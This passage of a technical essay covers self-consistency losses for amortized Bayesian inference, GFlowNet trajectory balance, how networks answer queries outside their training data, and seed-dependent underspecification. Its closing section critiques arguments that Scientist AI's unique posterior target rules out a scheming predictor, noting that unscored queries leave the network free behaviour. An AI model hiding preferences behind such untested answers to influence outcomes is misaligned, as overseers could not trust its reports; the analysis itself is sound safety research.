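Another training query can determine the missing probability. If the trainer also asks about late days without a signal fault and the answer is y, the law of total probability gives P(B | A and C) = (0.5 − 0.9y) / 0.1. But this multiplies any error in y by nine, so if the network were off by 0.02 on the common case, the implied answer for the rare one would be off by 0.18.

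With more variables, finding the range means searching over all joint distributions. Each known answer gives a linear equation in the probabilities of the combinations of values. For example, P(B | A) = 0.5 means P(A and B) = 0.5 · P(A). Two linear programs then give the highest and lowest values of a new answer, each with one unknown per combination, or about a million unknowns for 20 variables. Even checking whether a list of answers is coherent can be hard. If the list gives probability 1 to each of several logical formulas, it is coherent exactly when all the formulas can be true together, and nobody knows an efficient general method for deciding that.

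### Rebuilding the joint distribution from conditionals

Some sets of conditional answers do determine everything else. An important case is the probability of each variable given all the others, which a network learns when its trainer hides one variable at a time. For two variables,

P(a, b) / P(a′, b′) = [P(a | b) / P(a′ | b)] · [P(b | a′) / P(b′ | a′)]

The first factor changes a to a′ while b stays fixed, and the second changes b to b′. With more variables, we can change them one at a time in the same way. This result is Brook's lemma, from 1964, which Julian Besag used in his 1974 work on spatial statistics.

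In the train example, P(B | A) = 0.5, so "late and missed" and "late and caught" are equally probable. P(A | B) = 0.77 makes "on time and missed" 0.3 times as probable as "late and missed". P(B | not A) = 0.1 makes "on time and caught" nine times as probable as "on time and missed". The four outcomes are therefore in the proportions 1 : 1 : 0.3 : 2.7, and dividing by their sum, 5, recovers the original joint distribution. This gives P(A) = 0.4, although nobody asked an unconditional question.

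The fourth conditional, P(A | not B), must now be 0.27. A network that answers each query separately could instead return 0.5, and then no joint distribution would match all four of its answers.

The calculation works only if every combination it passes through has positive probability. Imagine a light that is on exactly when its switch is up. The state of each can be inferred with certainty from the other, whether the light is on 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time. Getting from "up and on" to "down and off" by changing one variable at a time means passing through a combination that never occurs, and the ratio there is 0/0. Besag's positivity condition excludes such cases by requiring that values that are possible individually are also possible together.

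Very small probabilities are almost as troublesome. Suppose the light fails one time in a million when the switch is up, and the switch is up one time in a million when the light is off. These probabilities imply that the switch is up half the time. If a network estimates the second probability as three in a million instead, the reconstruction has the switch up three quarters of the time, even though the KL divergence of the network's error is less than a millionth of a nat.

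### Turning coherence into a training signal

Even when the trained answers determine the rest, a query-by-query network doesn't carry out the calculation unless something in training makes it do so. A consistency loss is a penalty on answers that together violate the laws of probability. For the train, one could add

[ln Q(A) + ln Q(B | A) − ln Q(B) − ln Q(A | B)]²

to the log loss. This needs no record of what happened on any day. If training has fixed the first two answers at 0.4 and 0.5, the penalty is zero when Q(B) · Q(A | B) = 0.2. The correct pair, 0.26 and 0.77, satisfies this, but so does the pair 0.4 and 0.5. A second penalty, for violating the law of total probability, fixes Q(B) at 0.26, and the two penalties together leave only the correct pair.

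Constraints from the laws of probability would be useful in amortized inference. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) explains that when real data differ from the simulations, the network's output can drift from the model's posterior toward something that reflects the network's training distribution and inductive biases. The trainer can't score the network on the real data in the usual way, because nobody knows the true parameters behind them.

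Bayes' rule supplies a check that doesn't need them. Let θ be the parameters and x a dataset. For the correct posterior,

ln p(θ) + ln p(x | θ) − ln p(θ | x) = ln p(x)

The right side doesn't contain θ, so the left side must have the same value for every θ. The trainer replaces p(θ | x) with the network's posterior q(θ | x), computes the left side for several parameter values, and penalizes the variance of the results.

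On a day when the passenger missed her connection, the unknown parameter is whether the train was late. If the network assigns probability 0.5 to a late train, the left side is ln(0.4 × 0.5 / 0.5) = −0.92 for "late" and ln(0.6 × 0.1 / 0.5) = −2.12 for "on time". With equal weights, the variance is 0.36. If the network assigns the correct probability, 0.77, both values are ln 0.26 and the variance is zero.

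Only the true posterior makes prior times likelihood divided by q the same for every θ. If that ratio is a constant c, then q equals prior times likelihood divided by c. Since q must add up to one, c must be p(x), and q must be the true posterior. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) give this proof in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* and conclude that the self-consistency loss is strictly proper when the likelihood is known. They also prove that adding it to the ordinary simulation loss never changes the target, whatever the source of the unlabeled data. These results hold for almost every dataset under the distributions used in training. A dataset that neither the simulator nor the unlabeled data source could produce contributes to neither loss.

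The choice of parameter values for the check also matters. Mishra and colleagues draw them from the network's current posterior, where they expect the largest contributions to the loss. Suppose the network gives 0.9999 to a late train. The variance is then only 0.006, less than if the network gave 0.5, and there is a 99.7 per cent chance that 32 draws will all be "late" and show no variance. Drawing from the prior instead would give a variance of about 15. The check is most likely to miss an error when the posterior contains separate possibilities and the network has dropped one of them. If the network only makes a bell-shaped posterior too narrow, its log density still varies across the draws, so the loss stays well above zero.

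The check also depends on knowing the likelihood. If a second network has to learn p(x | θ), the two networks can satisfy the check while ignoring the data. For example, one network could give a late train probability 0.4 whether or not the passenger missed her connection, while the other gives a missed connection a fixed probability whether or not the train was late, and the consistency loss would be zero. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference* gives the general form of this example and concludes that a learned likelihood needs another loss alongside the consistency check. The paper that introduced the method, *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2023), likewise says that the consistency term narrows the set of admissible solutions and the ordinary likelihood loss finds the correct one among them.

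### Results with unlabeled data

In the simplest experiment of the 2025 paper, the network had to infer ten unknown means from a noisy measurement of each. It trained on 1,024 simulations with means drawn around 0, plus 32 unlabeled observations centered on 3. Without the consistency loss, the network failed even on observations centered on 2, where its posterior had almost no spread. With the loss, the posterior stayed nearly exact well beyond 3, and as few as four unlabeled observations clearly improved the results.

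No theorem covers the results beyond 3. In this model, the correct posterior has a constant spread and a mean equal to half the observation, so continuing in a straight line happens to give the right answer. That may explain part of the success.

Mishra and colleagues ran a harder test on real data. The model predicts changes in yearly air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States using the previous change, household debt and national income. They trained the network on 1,024 simulations and applied the consistency loss to real data from 4, 8 or all 15 countries. They then compared the network's posteriors for all 15 with those from Stan, a program for Markov chain Monte Carlo. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the network's samples would have to move to match Stan's.

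| Parameter | Simulations only | 4 countries | 8 countries | 15 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| Effect of previous change | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| Effect of debt | 0.154 | 0.112 | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| Effect of income | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.013 |
| Log of noise level | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.170 | 0.011 |

In the last column, the consistency loss covered every country in the test. In the eight-country column, it covered eight of them, and the other seven were new. If those eight were as accurate as they are in the last column, the seven new countries would average about 0.35 for the noise level, which is no better than the overall average without the consistency loss. The same calculation gives about 0.11 for the effect of the previous change, so the new countries probably did benefit there.

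A comparison in the paper's appendix shows how much the choice of data for the consistency checks matters. With 40,960 simulations and no consistency loss, the distance for the noise level was 0.227. It was 0.459 when the consistency loss used simulated data, as in the 2023 method, and 0.016 when the loss used the real data from all 15 countries.

The paper also tested a seven-parameter model of a firing neuron. The unlabeled data came from a wider range of parameter values than the labeled simulations. The consistency loss reduced the bias of the network's predictions on almost all of 1,000 test datasets from outside the simulated range.

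Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, separately measured accuracy on data left out of the consistency loss. Their networks estimated p(x), which statisticians use to compare models. When the loss included eight of the 15 countries, accuracy improved mainly for those eight, though estimates for the other seven were still better than with no consistency loss. Response times from 17 people in a word-recognition task showed the same pattern. The estimates were almost perfect when the loss included all 17 people, and when it included only ten, the errors were slightly larger for the seven left out. The consistency loss did not appear to help on the response times when a second network had to learn the likelihood.

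The gains can also disappear when training moves on to new data. Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026), in *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, trained a network on simulations, then on one collection of data after another using only the consistency loss. In a linear regression with ten collections, nine of them real, the final network was worse across the collections than one trained on simulations alone. The objective no longer included the earlier data, so updates for new data could overwrite what the network had learned.

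Keeping a tenth of each earlier collection in the loss prevented most of this forgetting. Penalizing changes to important network weights also helped, but less. Training on eight real datasets from attention experiments and one simulated dataset produced no clear forgetting, even without these measures. The paper suggests that the datasets may have been similar enough for training on one to preserve accuracy on the others.

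### Trajectory balance

A related check is used to train generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which build objects such as molecules through a sequence of random steps. The network is trained to produce each object x with probability proportional to a given positive reward R(x). It may reach the same molecule by adding its parts in different orders, so the probability of producing that molecule is a sum over all those routes, which may be too many to add up.

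Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, avoid the sum by checking one route at a time. The network learns a forward policy P_F, which chooses the next step, a backward policy P_B, which assigns probabilities to the possible previous steps, and a number Z for the total reward. For a route τ that ends at x, the loss is

L(τ) = (ln [Z · P_F(τ) / (R(x) · P_B(τ | x))])²

where P_F(τ) and P_B(τ | x) are products over the steps. If the loss is zero on every route, then Z · P_F(τ) = R(x) · P_B(τ | x). Summing over all routes to x removes P_B, because the backward probabilities of those routes add up to one. What remains is that the network produces x with probability R(x)/Z. Since these probabilities add up to one, Z must be the total reward.

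When only one route leads to each object, this is closely related to the variance loss. If the objects are parameter values and the reward is prior times likelihood, Z should equal p(x) for the dataset x. For a fixed way of drawing routes, setting ln Z to the mean of ln R − ln P_F minimizes the average squared loss, and the minimum is the variance of ln R − ln P_F.

The proof requires zero loss on every route, so the guarantee for the average loss applies only when training samples every route with positive probability. Suppose a network can build three molecules with rewards 1, 2 and 5, each by a single route. The correct probabilities are 1/8, 1/4 and 5/8, with Z = 8. If training never samples the third route, the network can set Z = 3 and produce the first two molecules with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The loss is then zero on every sampled route, but the network never produces the molecule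 with the highest reward.

This can happen because training usually samples routes from the network's own policy. Whitammer and colleagues mention a common alternative, a "tempered" policy, which spreads probability more evenly and so explores more. A policy that gives every step a positive probability formally meets the condition, but training may still never sample a very improbable route.

### Consistency as an average over checks

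Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, puts log loss and consistency penalties in one framework. A probabilistic dependency graph is a collection of conditional distributions p_L(Y | X), which may contradict each other. Each has a weight β_L for how much confidence the modeler has in it. The incompatibility of a joint distribution μ with the collection is

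Inc(μ) = Σ β_L · E[KL(μ(Y | x) ‖ p_L(Y | x))]

where the sum runs over the conditionals and E averages over contexts x drawn from μ. The inconsistency of the collection is the lowest incompatibility that any joint distribution can achieve.

For example, suppose two forecasts put the chance of a late train at 0.3 and 0.5, each with weight 1. The best compromise distribution μ puts it at about 0.396, and the inconsistency is 0.043 nats. If we replace the 0.5 forecast with an observation, known with certainty, that the train was late, μ has to agree with the observation, and the inconsistency with the 0.3 forecast is −ln 0.3, which is the ordinary log loss. Richardson proves that cross-entropy on a labeled dataset arises in the same way, apart from a constant, when the modeler has unlimited confidence in the data. Bengio and colleagues cite this work when they describe Scientist AI's training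 as removing epistemic inconsistencies.

The average over contexts has the same weakness as average log loss, because it gives little weight to improbable contexts. Suppose two parts of a system answer 0.9 and 0.2 to the same question about signal faults, each with weight 1. On days with a fault, the inconsistency between them is 0.693 nats. If the system also assigns a probability of 0.001 to a fault, with weight 1, the inconsistency of the whole collection is only 0.0005 nats. If it assigns a probability of zero instead, the contradiction adds no inconsistency.

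Giving every check its own weight doesn't remove the problem, because there are so many checks. For 20 yes/no variables, the product rule alone gives about 50 million combinations of two variables and a context, before counting the context's possible values. This is nearly five times the number of choices of target and evidence. A small total loss therefore only loosely limits the penalty for a rarely used check, as it does for a rare query. It doesn't limit the penalty for a check that training never uses.

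A network that passed every check could still be wrong, because every joint distribution gives coherent answers. For example, the passenger might actually miss her connection on 90 per cent of late days with a signal fault. A network could answer 0.001 instead and stay coherent by answering 0.555 for late days without a fault, where the correct answer is 0.456. If neither question appears in training, this network can still have the minimum log loss and a consistency loss of zero.

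## How trained networks answer outside their training queries

A trained network still gives an answer when its training objective does not determine one. Repeating the training run exactly, with the same random seed, produces the same answer. The architecture, initial weights, optimizer and any regularization together determine that answer, and in the simplest models we can work it out by hand.

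### A query the weights never move toward

Suppose a model represents each query as a list of numbers x and computes its log-odds from a list of weights w:

ln[q / (1 − q)] = w · x

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. For log loss, the slope with respect to the answer q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), as in the lawn example, and q changes with the log-odds at the rate q(1 − q). Multiplying the two leaves q − p, so the slope of the whole training loss with respect to the weights is

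∇L = Σ π_i (q_i − p_i) x_i

At each step, gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of this slope from the weights. Every change to w is therefore a sum of multiples of training inputs. Now take a query u that is orthogonal to all of them, so that x_i · u = 0 for every i. After one step,

w_new · u = w_old · u − η Σ π_i (q_i − p_i)(x_i · u) = w_old · u

The answer on u stays at its initial value however long training lasts, whether each step uses all the training queries or a random batch of them.

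For example, suppose the only training query is x = (1, 2), with a target probability of 0.953, or a log-odds of 3. The query u = (2, −1) is orthogonal to x. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves along the direction (1, 2) and converges to w = (0.6, 1.2), which gives a log-odds of 3 on x and 0 on u. Adding any multiple c of (2, −1) to these weights fits the training query equally well but raises their squared length from 1.8 to 1.8 + 5c². Gradient descent from zero thus finds the shortest weight vector that fits the training query, although the objective has no penalty on length.

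A different optimizer can give a different answer. The widely used Adam optimizer divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. In this example the second gradient is always twice the first. The division cancels this factor of two, so both weights move by the same amount and end at (1, 1), if we ignore the tiny constant Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. The log-odds are still 3 on x but are now 1 on u.

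Weight decay adds a penalty (κ/2)|w|² to the loss. Each step then also multiplies the weights by 1 − ηκ, and since the data never push back along u,

w_t · u = (1 − ηκ)^t (w_0 · u)

With η = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, an initial answer of 0.881 on u falls to 0.676 after 1,000 steps and 0.503 after 5,000, and approaches 0.5 as training continues.

| Training method | Final weights | Answer on x (target 0.953) | Answer on u |
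|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (0.6, 1.2) | 0.953 | 0.5 |
| Gradient descent from (0.8, −0.4) | (1.4, 0.8) | 0.953 | 0.881 |
| Adam from (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.953 | 0.731 |
| Gradient descent from (0.8, −0.4) with weight decay | (0.576, 1.152) | 0.947 | 0.5 |

Weight decay removes the freedom on u because the penalized loss has a unique minimum. But the resulting answer on u, 0.5, matches the target only by coincidence, and the penalty also pulls the answer on x slightly away from its target.

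Most models also have an intercept, which works like an input that always equals 1, so no query is orthogonal to the training queries. The argument still applies to whatever part of a query is new. Suppose a model predicts from a list of ingredients whether a diner will finish a dish, and no dish in training contains saffron. The saffron weight keeps its initial value, so adding saffron shifts the log-odds by an amount unrelated to food. Weight decay removes this shift, and the model ignores saffron, much as the linear network trained without "not" almost ignored that word.

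### What survives in a deep network

The first layer of a fully connected network behaves in the same way. Gradient descent changes its weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so its response to saffron keeps its initial value. The later layers act on that response and do change, so the network's final answer about saffron can change a lot during training even though no training query contains saffron. With weight decay, the first layer's response to saffron shrinks to zero, and saffron stops affecting the network's answer. The limit of 0.5 doesn't carry over, because the answer to a query with nothing familiar in it depends on the constant terms (biases) in all the layers.

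Training an infinitely wide network on squared error is equivalent to kernel regression if its random initial weights are suitably scaled and its training steps are infinitesimally small (the "neural tangent kernel" regime). The output at a query moves from its initial value by a weighted sum of kernel values between that query and the training queries, so it stays at its initial value if all those kernel values are zero. This is only an approximation for networks of ordinary size, because their internal features also change during training.

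In practice, a query is also rarely exactly orthogonal to all the training queries. Enough photographs will span every direction in pixel space, so a new photograph can be unfamiliar only in how it combines features. We can describe how networks answer such queries only by looking at particular architectures.

### Far out along a ray

A network of ReLU units divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a straight-line function on each. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are only finitely many, the ray must eventually enter a region and stay there. From then on, the log-odds at α times the input x are

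log-odds(αx) = sα + c

for some constants s and c. Unless s is exactly zero, the probability tends to 0 or 1 as α grows.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for any number of classes, the probability of one class tends to 1 along almost every ray, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in the final region. They call this condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it.

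A network with two ReLU units and log-odds 2·ReLU(t) − 3·ReLU(t − 1) is trained on doses t from 0 to 1.5. At a dose of 1.5, it outputs a probability of 0.82. Its log-odds keep falling by 1 per unit of dose, so it outputs 0.5 at a dose of 3 and 0.0009 at a dose of 10. The slope at the upper end of the training range determines how the output changes beyond it, regardless of what happens to patients at those doses.

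A ReLU network's predictions can become nearly linear just outside the training range. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* proves that, for an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network trained on squared error, the slope of the predictions along a ray approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance along the ray. In the paper's experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99.

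Such a network can be accurate far from its training data only if the target function is also nearly straight along rays from the origin. The same paper shows that the training data must include inputs in every direction from the origin as well. When one input variable was constant in training, or took only positive values, networks often extrapolated badly even though the true function was linear.

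A designer can choose how a network answers far from the training data by changing its architecture, without changing the data. A tanh unit levels off at −1 or 1, so a tanh network's log-odds along almost every ray approach a finite limit, and its probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues prove that a network of radial basis functions, which respond only near particular points, gives all classes nearly equal probability far from those points. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU units but adds an extra class, which dominates the original classes far from the data.

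Hein and colleagues also measured how much they had to multiply the pixel values of random-noise images before a network gave some class a probability of 99.9 per cent. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for one trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers (SVHN). Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. But after the researchers forced the values back into range, the networks still gave some class a probability above 95 per cent for at least 98.7 per cent of the images.

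### Falling back on the average

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks' predictions moved closer to a single constant as inputs became less like the training data. They trained networks on eight datasets, mostly of images but including one of Amazon reviews, and tested them on inputs such as blurred faces and sketches of objects. They measured how unfamiliar the new inputs were by how easily a separate classifier could tell them from the training inputs. The trend held for three loss functions, with five training runs per model.

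The constant was close to the best prediction that ignores the input. For log loss, that prediction is the frequency of each label in training. For a yes/no predictor, it is the share of training queries whose answer was yes, which depends on the questions the trainer chose. If 80 per cent of the training statements were true, a network with this tendency would drift toward 0.8 on a statement unlike those in training. If the trainer included the negation of every statement, it would drift toward 0.5.

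Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the size of the signals inside the network. Each trained layer responds strongly only to the few directions that the training inputs tend to occupy. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside these directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. When the researchers computed the last layers' output with no incoming signal, it was close to the constant. They also prove a version of the shrinking for deep ReLU networks that have no biases and take inputs of length at most 1. In these networks, gradient descent favors layers that each respond to roughly one direction, and more so as the network gets deeper and wider.

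A designer can exploit a network's tendency to fall back on averages. In one experiment, the network predicted the reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the right class out of ten, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that predicts the averages abstains. The network abstained more often as the images got noisier. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

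The tendency has exceptions. Images of digits altered to fool the network produced larger internal signals than normal images, and predictions further from the constant. When a network estimated ages from photographs of faces, blurring the photographs moved its predictions toward the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away. The network gave the speckled faces higher ages, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

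Both findings can be true of one network. Suppose we multiply an unfamiliar input by α and the network's log-odds are 0.02α. At α = 1 the answer is 0.505, close to the fallback value of 0.5, and at α = 500 it is 0.99995. Hein and colleagues let the input grow without limit, so even a tiny slope eventually makes the answer nearly certain. Kang and colleagues kept inputs at an ordinary size and made their content unfamiliar, which makes the slope small. Sentences seem closer to the second case, because they can't be scaled up in this way.

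Networks can give extreme answers even when the inputs are bounded. The table gives the average probability that Hein and colleagues' ordinary networks assigned to their top class. For the last column, the researchers searched the neighborhood of each noise image for the input with the highest top-class probability.

| Training data | Own test images | Unrelated images | Noise | Worst input found near the noise |
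|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.991 | 0.654 (clothing) | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.980 | 0.732 (CIFAR-10) | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| Ten object types (CIFAR-10) | 0.949 | 0.800 (house numbers) | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| A hundred object types (CIFAR-100) | 0.751 | 0.570 (house numbers) | 0.614 | 1.000 |

The middle columns show the networks reverting in the direction Kang and colleagues reported, but only partially. Full reversion would give values of about 0.1 in the first three rows and 0.01 in the last. The final column shows that networks can follow a pattern on average and still fail completely in the worst case, as they did on rare queries.

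Hein and colleagues then added noise images to the training set, with equal probabilities for all classes as the target. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on fresh noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, but the search still found inputs at 0.985. Training on the results of such searches as well lowered that figure to 0.112. On photographs from CIFAR-100, confidence stayed at about 0.76 after either change. Both changes in effect enlarged the support of π, and the benefit didn't extend very far beyond the new queries.

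### Equal test scores, different answers

A network's random seed determines its initial weights and the order of its training examples. In the logistic example, changing the initial weights changed the answer on u from 0.5 to 0.881 without affecting the answer on x. Several experiments have tested whether large networks behave the same way.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs started from the same pretrained model and used the same data, differing only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final layer. On ordinary test sentences, every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

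The researchers then tried sentence pairs in which both sentences use the same words but the first doesn't imply the second. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Second sentence derived by | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping subject and object | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 |
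| Misreading a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% | 18 |
| Misreading a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% | 14 |
| Misreading a conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% | 15 |
| Misreading a passive | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1 |

In the last row, all 100 runs agreed on the passives and all were wrong, so a small spread across seeds doesn't show that the answers are accurate.

Some of this spread could be luck in the choice of test sentences. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task and separated this luck from real differences between runs. For the smaller model, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimate for real differences alone was 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Luck can't explain the spread McCoy and colleagues found, since it would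 give a standard deviation of at most 5 points even with only 100 independent test sentences. There is also some evidence of a real division among the runs. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the runs that did well on the word-overlap sentences and those that did badly lie in separate basins of the loss surface.

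D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem when those predictors behave differently on data from outside that distribution.

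D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early data determine this difference but not β and D separately. If infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, β could be 0.3 with D = 10 days, or 1.2 with D = 1 day. In the standard model, about 30 per cent of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and 1.5 per cent in the second. When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, the initial guess for D determined the forecast.

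"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports that image classifiers differing only in their random seed can score almost the same on ordinary test photographs but vary more on distorted ones. Its experiments included 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, trained with different seeds. Their accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The experiments also included 30 fine-tuned copies of a larger network that had first trained on 300 million images. These were much more accurate on distorted images, but the spread didn't shrink for every type of distortion. On low-contrast images, their standard deviation was 1.9 points, against 0.8 for ResNet-50.

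Checking where two trained networks disagree can miss bad answers outside the training distribution, because both may give the same wrong answer. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, conjecture that two classifiers of the same type, trained independently until they fit their training data perfectly, agree about as often as they are right. They add that this fails on inputs from other distributions. It failed in D'Amour and colleagues' results on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies agreed 49 per cent of the time but averaged only 26 per cent accuracy, so a typical pair gave the same wrong answer on at least 23 per cent of the photographs. For the larger network, agreement was 75 per cent and accuracy 52 per cent, which gives the same minimum.

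With little training data, even the ordinary test score can depend on the seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) compared five seeds on standard language tasks, with no change of distribution. The variance in accuracy was 18.2 on one textual entailment task (a standard deviation of about 4.3 points) but only 0.07 on a duplicate-question task. The paper attributes the low variance to features such as larger datasets or simpler decision boundaries. It doesn't test whether the spread that McCoy and colleagues found persists in newer and larger models, so their range of 0 to 66 per cent is best read as proof that such a spread can happen, not as an estimate for today's systems.

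### Comparing amortized networks with a reference posterior

The target in most of these experiments was a label, but an amortized network's target is a posterior. Researchers can sometimes compute that posterior by a slower method, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), and compare it with the network's answer, as in the tests on European air traffic.

*Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) measures how unusual a query is before judging the answer. The researchers trained a network on two million simulated pairs of unknown quantities and observations and tested it on four new observations. They measured each one's distance from the average training observation as a normalized radius. Three of the radii were between 0.30 and 0.88, close to or below the training median of 0.85. The fourth was 2.53. Only about 2,400 training observations (0.12 per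 cent) were further out, so strictly speaking the query is rare rather than outside the training support.

An MCMC method used the network's samples as proposals, accepting or rejecting each one using the known likelihood. If the network's posterior were exact, the method would accept every proposal. On the harder version of the problem, which has a more concentrated posterior, improvements to the method raised the acceptance rate by 9 to 40 percentage points for the three ordinary observations but by at most 4 for the unusual one. According to the paper, researchers analyzing gravitational waves have reported a similar loss of efficiency.

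The accept/reject step both measures the error and, given enough proposals, corrects it, at least if every plausible value has some chance of being proposed by the network. But it needs the likelihood and extra computation at every query, which reduces the speed advantage of amortization. Like the self-consistency check, it can also miss a possible explanation that the network leaves out.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studies networks that take a whole dataset and a new input and return a prediction in a single pass. It compares their predictions with a reference computed from MCMC chains pooled with equal weight. The network's error was several times larger than the reference's own error from limited computation, and it came from a few inputs rather than a few datasets. The network's error also grew relative to the variation between chains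 as the dataset got larger. The network's match to the reference also depends on the input distribution used in pretraining, which is consistent with the error bounds for rare queries.

The network was nevertheless well calibrated: events to which it gave a probability of 0.3 happened about 30 per cent of the time. Calibration is a much weaker property than matching the posterior. In the lawn example, it rains on one night in eight, so a forecaster who always gives rain a probability of 1/8 is perfectly calibrated, even though the posterior is 0.3 when the lawn is wet. A network that gives the average probability could also pass a calibration test.

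Without a reference posterior, such errors are hard to detect. MCMC has standard convergence checks, and *Posterior SBC* (2025) points out that amortized inference has nothing similar. It proposes testing calibration on simulated data that resemble the actual observation, which takes almost no extra computation. The simulations come from the model, so the test can't show what happens if the real data come from a different process.

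### From tested queries to untested ones

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 queries at random from some distribution and finds no bad answers. If the true rate of bad answers were 0.1 per cent, the chance of finding none would be only 5 per cent, so the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. This conclusion applies only to that network and that distribution. A network from a new training run can behave differently, as the BERT experiment showed, and so can the same network on queries from another distribution.

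The conclusion would extend further only if doing well on one unfamiliar test predicted doing well on another. D'Amour and colleagues checked this using copies of a network trained from different seeds. Copies that did better on one kind of image distortion did not reliably do better on another, and the correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero for every pair they compared.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tracked how OLMo2 and OPT language models performed on several out-of-distribution test sets during fine-tuning. They then measured how performance on each pair of test sets correlated after controlling for in-distribution performance. Whether the correlation for a given pair was positive or negative depended strongly on the model.

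Experiments can still establish useful regularities, such as the drift toward the training average, and a proposed mechanism gives some reason to expect the same regularities on similar queries. But Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet specify which properties of a new distribution make this drift reliable, and they learned how networks respond to the speckled faces only by testing them. For a query unlike any tested so far, the evidence supports a guess about the answer but no bound on the error.

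## Does a unique posterior leave the trained predictor no free behavior?

Tests can't bound the error on an unfamiliar query, so Bengio and colleagues, who designed Scientist AI, look for assurance in the training target. They argue that the posterior P_n is honest because the prior and the data determine it, with no separate reporting policy that could distort an answer to influence what happens. If P_n is also the only minimizer of the training objective, a network at the minimum must give P_n's answers, regardless of their consequences.

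*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that if the posterior is unique, a hidden process with preferences about the world would have no equally correct answers to choose among. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that training on a fixed dataset never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, and concludes that such training "does not produce a schemer".

This reasoning combines three claims that need separate support. The first is that the target is uniquely determined, which is true wherever P_n has a defined value, although a designer still chooses the prior and the data. The second is that every minimizer equals the target, which depends on which queries the objective scores. The third is that training produces a network that equals the target exactly, which no finite training run can be expected to do.

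### Uniqueness on every query

Under Requirement 3.34 of the 2026 paper, an objective J must be zero at P_n and positive at every other predictor, including any that differs from P_n on only one query in the family. Any sequence of predictors whose J goes to zero must also converge to P_n on each query.

Let J be the excess log loss when queries are drawn from π. P_n is the only minimizer of J exactly when π gives every query positive probability. In that case KL(q) ≤ J/π(q) for each query q, so KL(q) goes to zero as J does. Consistency losses could relax the condition on π in cases where the answers to scored queries determine the answer to an unscored query.

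*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* attributes the remaining indeterminacy to contexts of probability zero and proposes to remove it by ensuring that questions are consistent. This does not determine the predictor's answer to a consistent question that training never scores.

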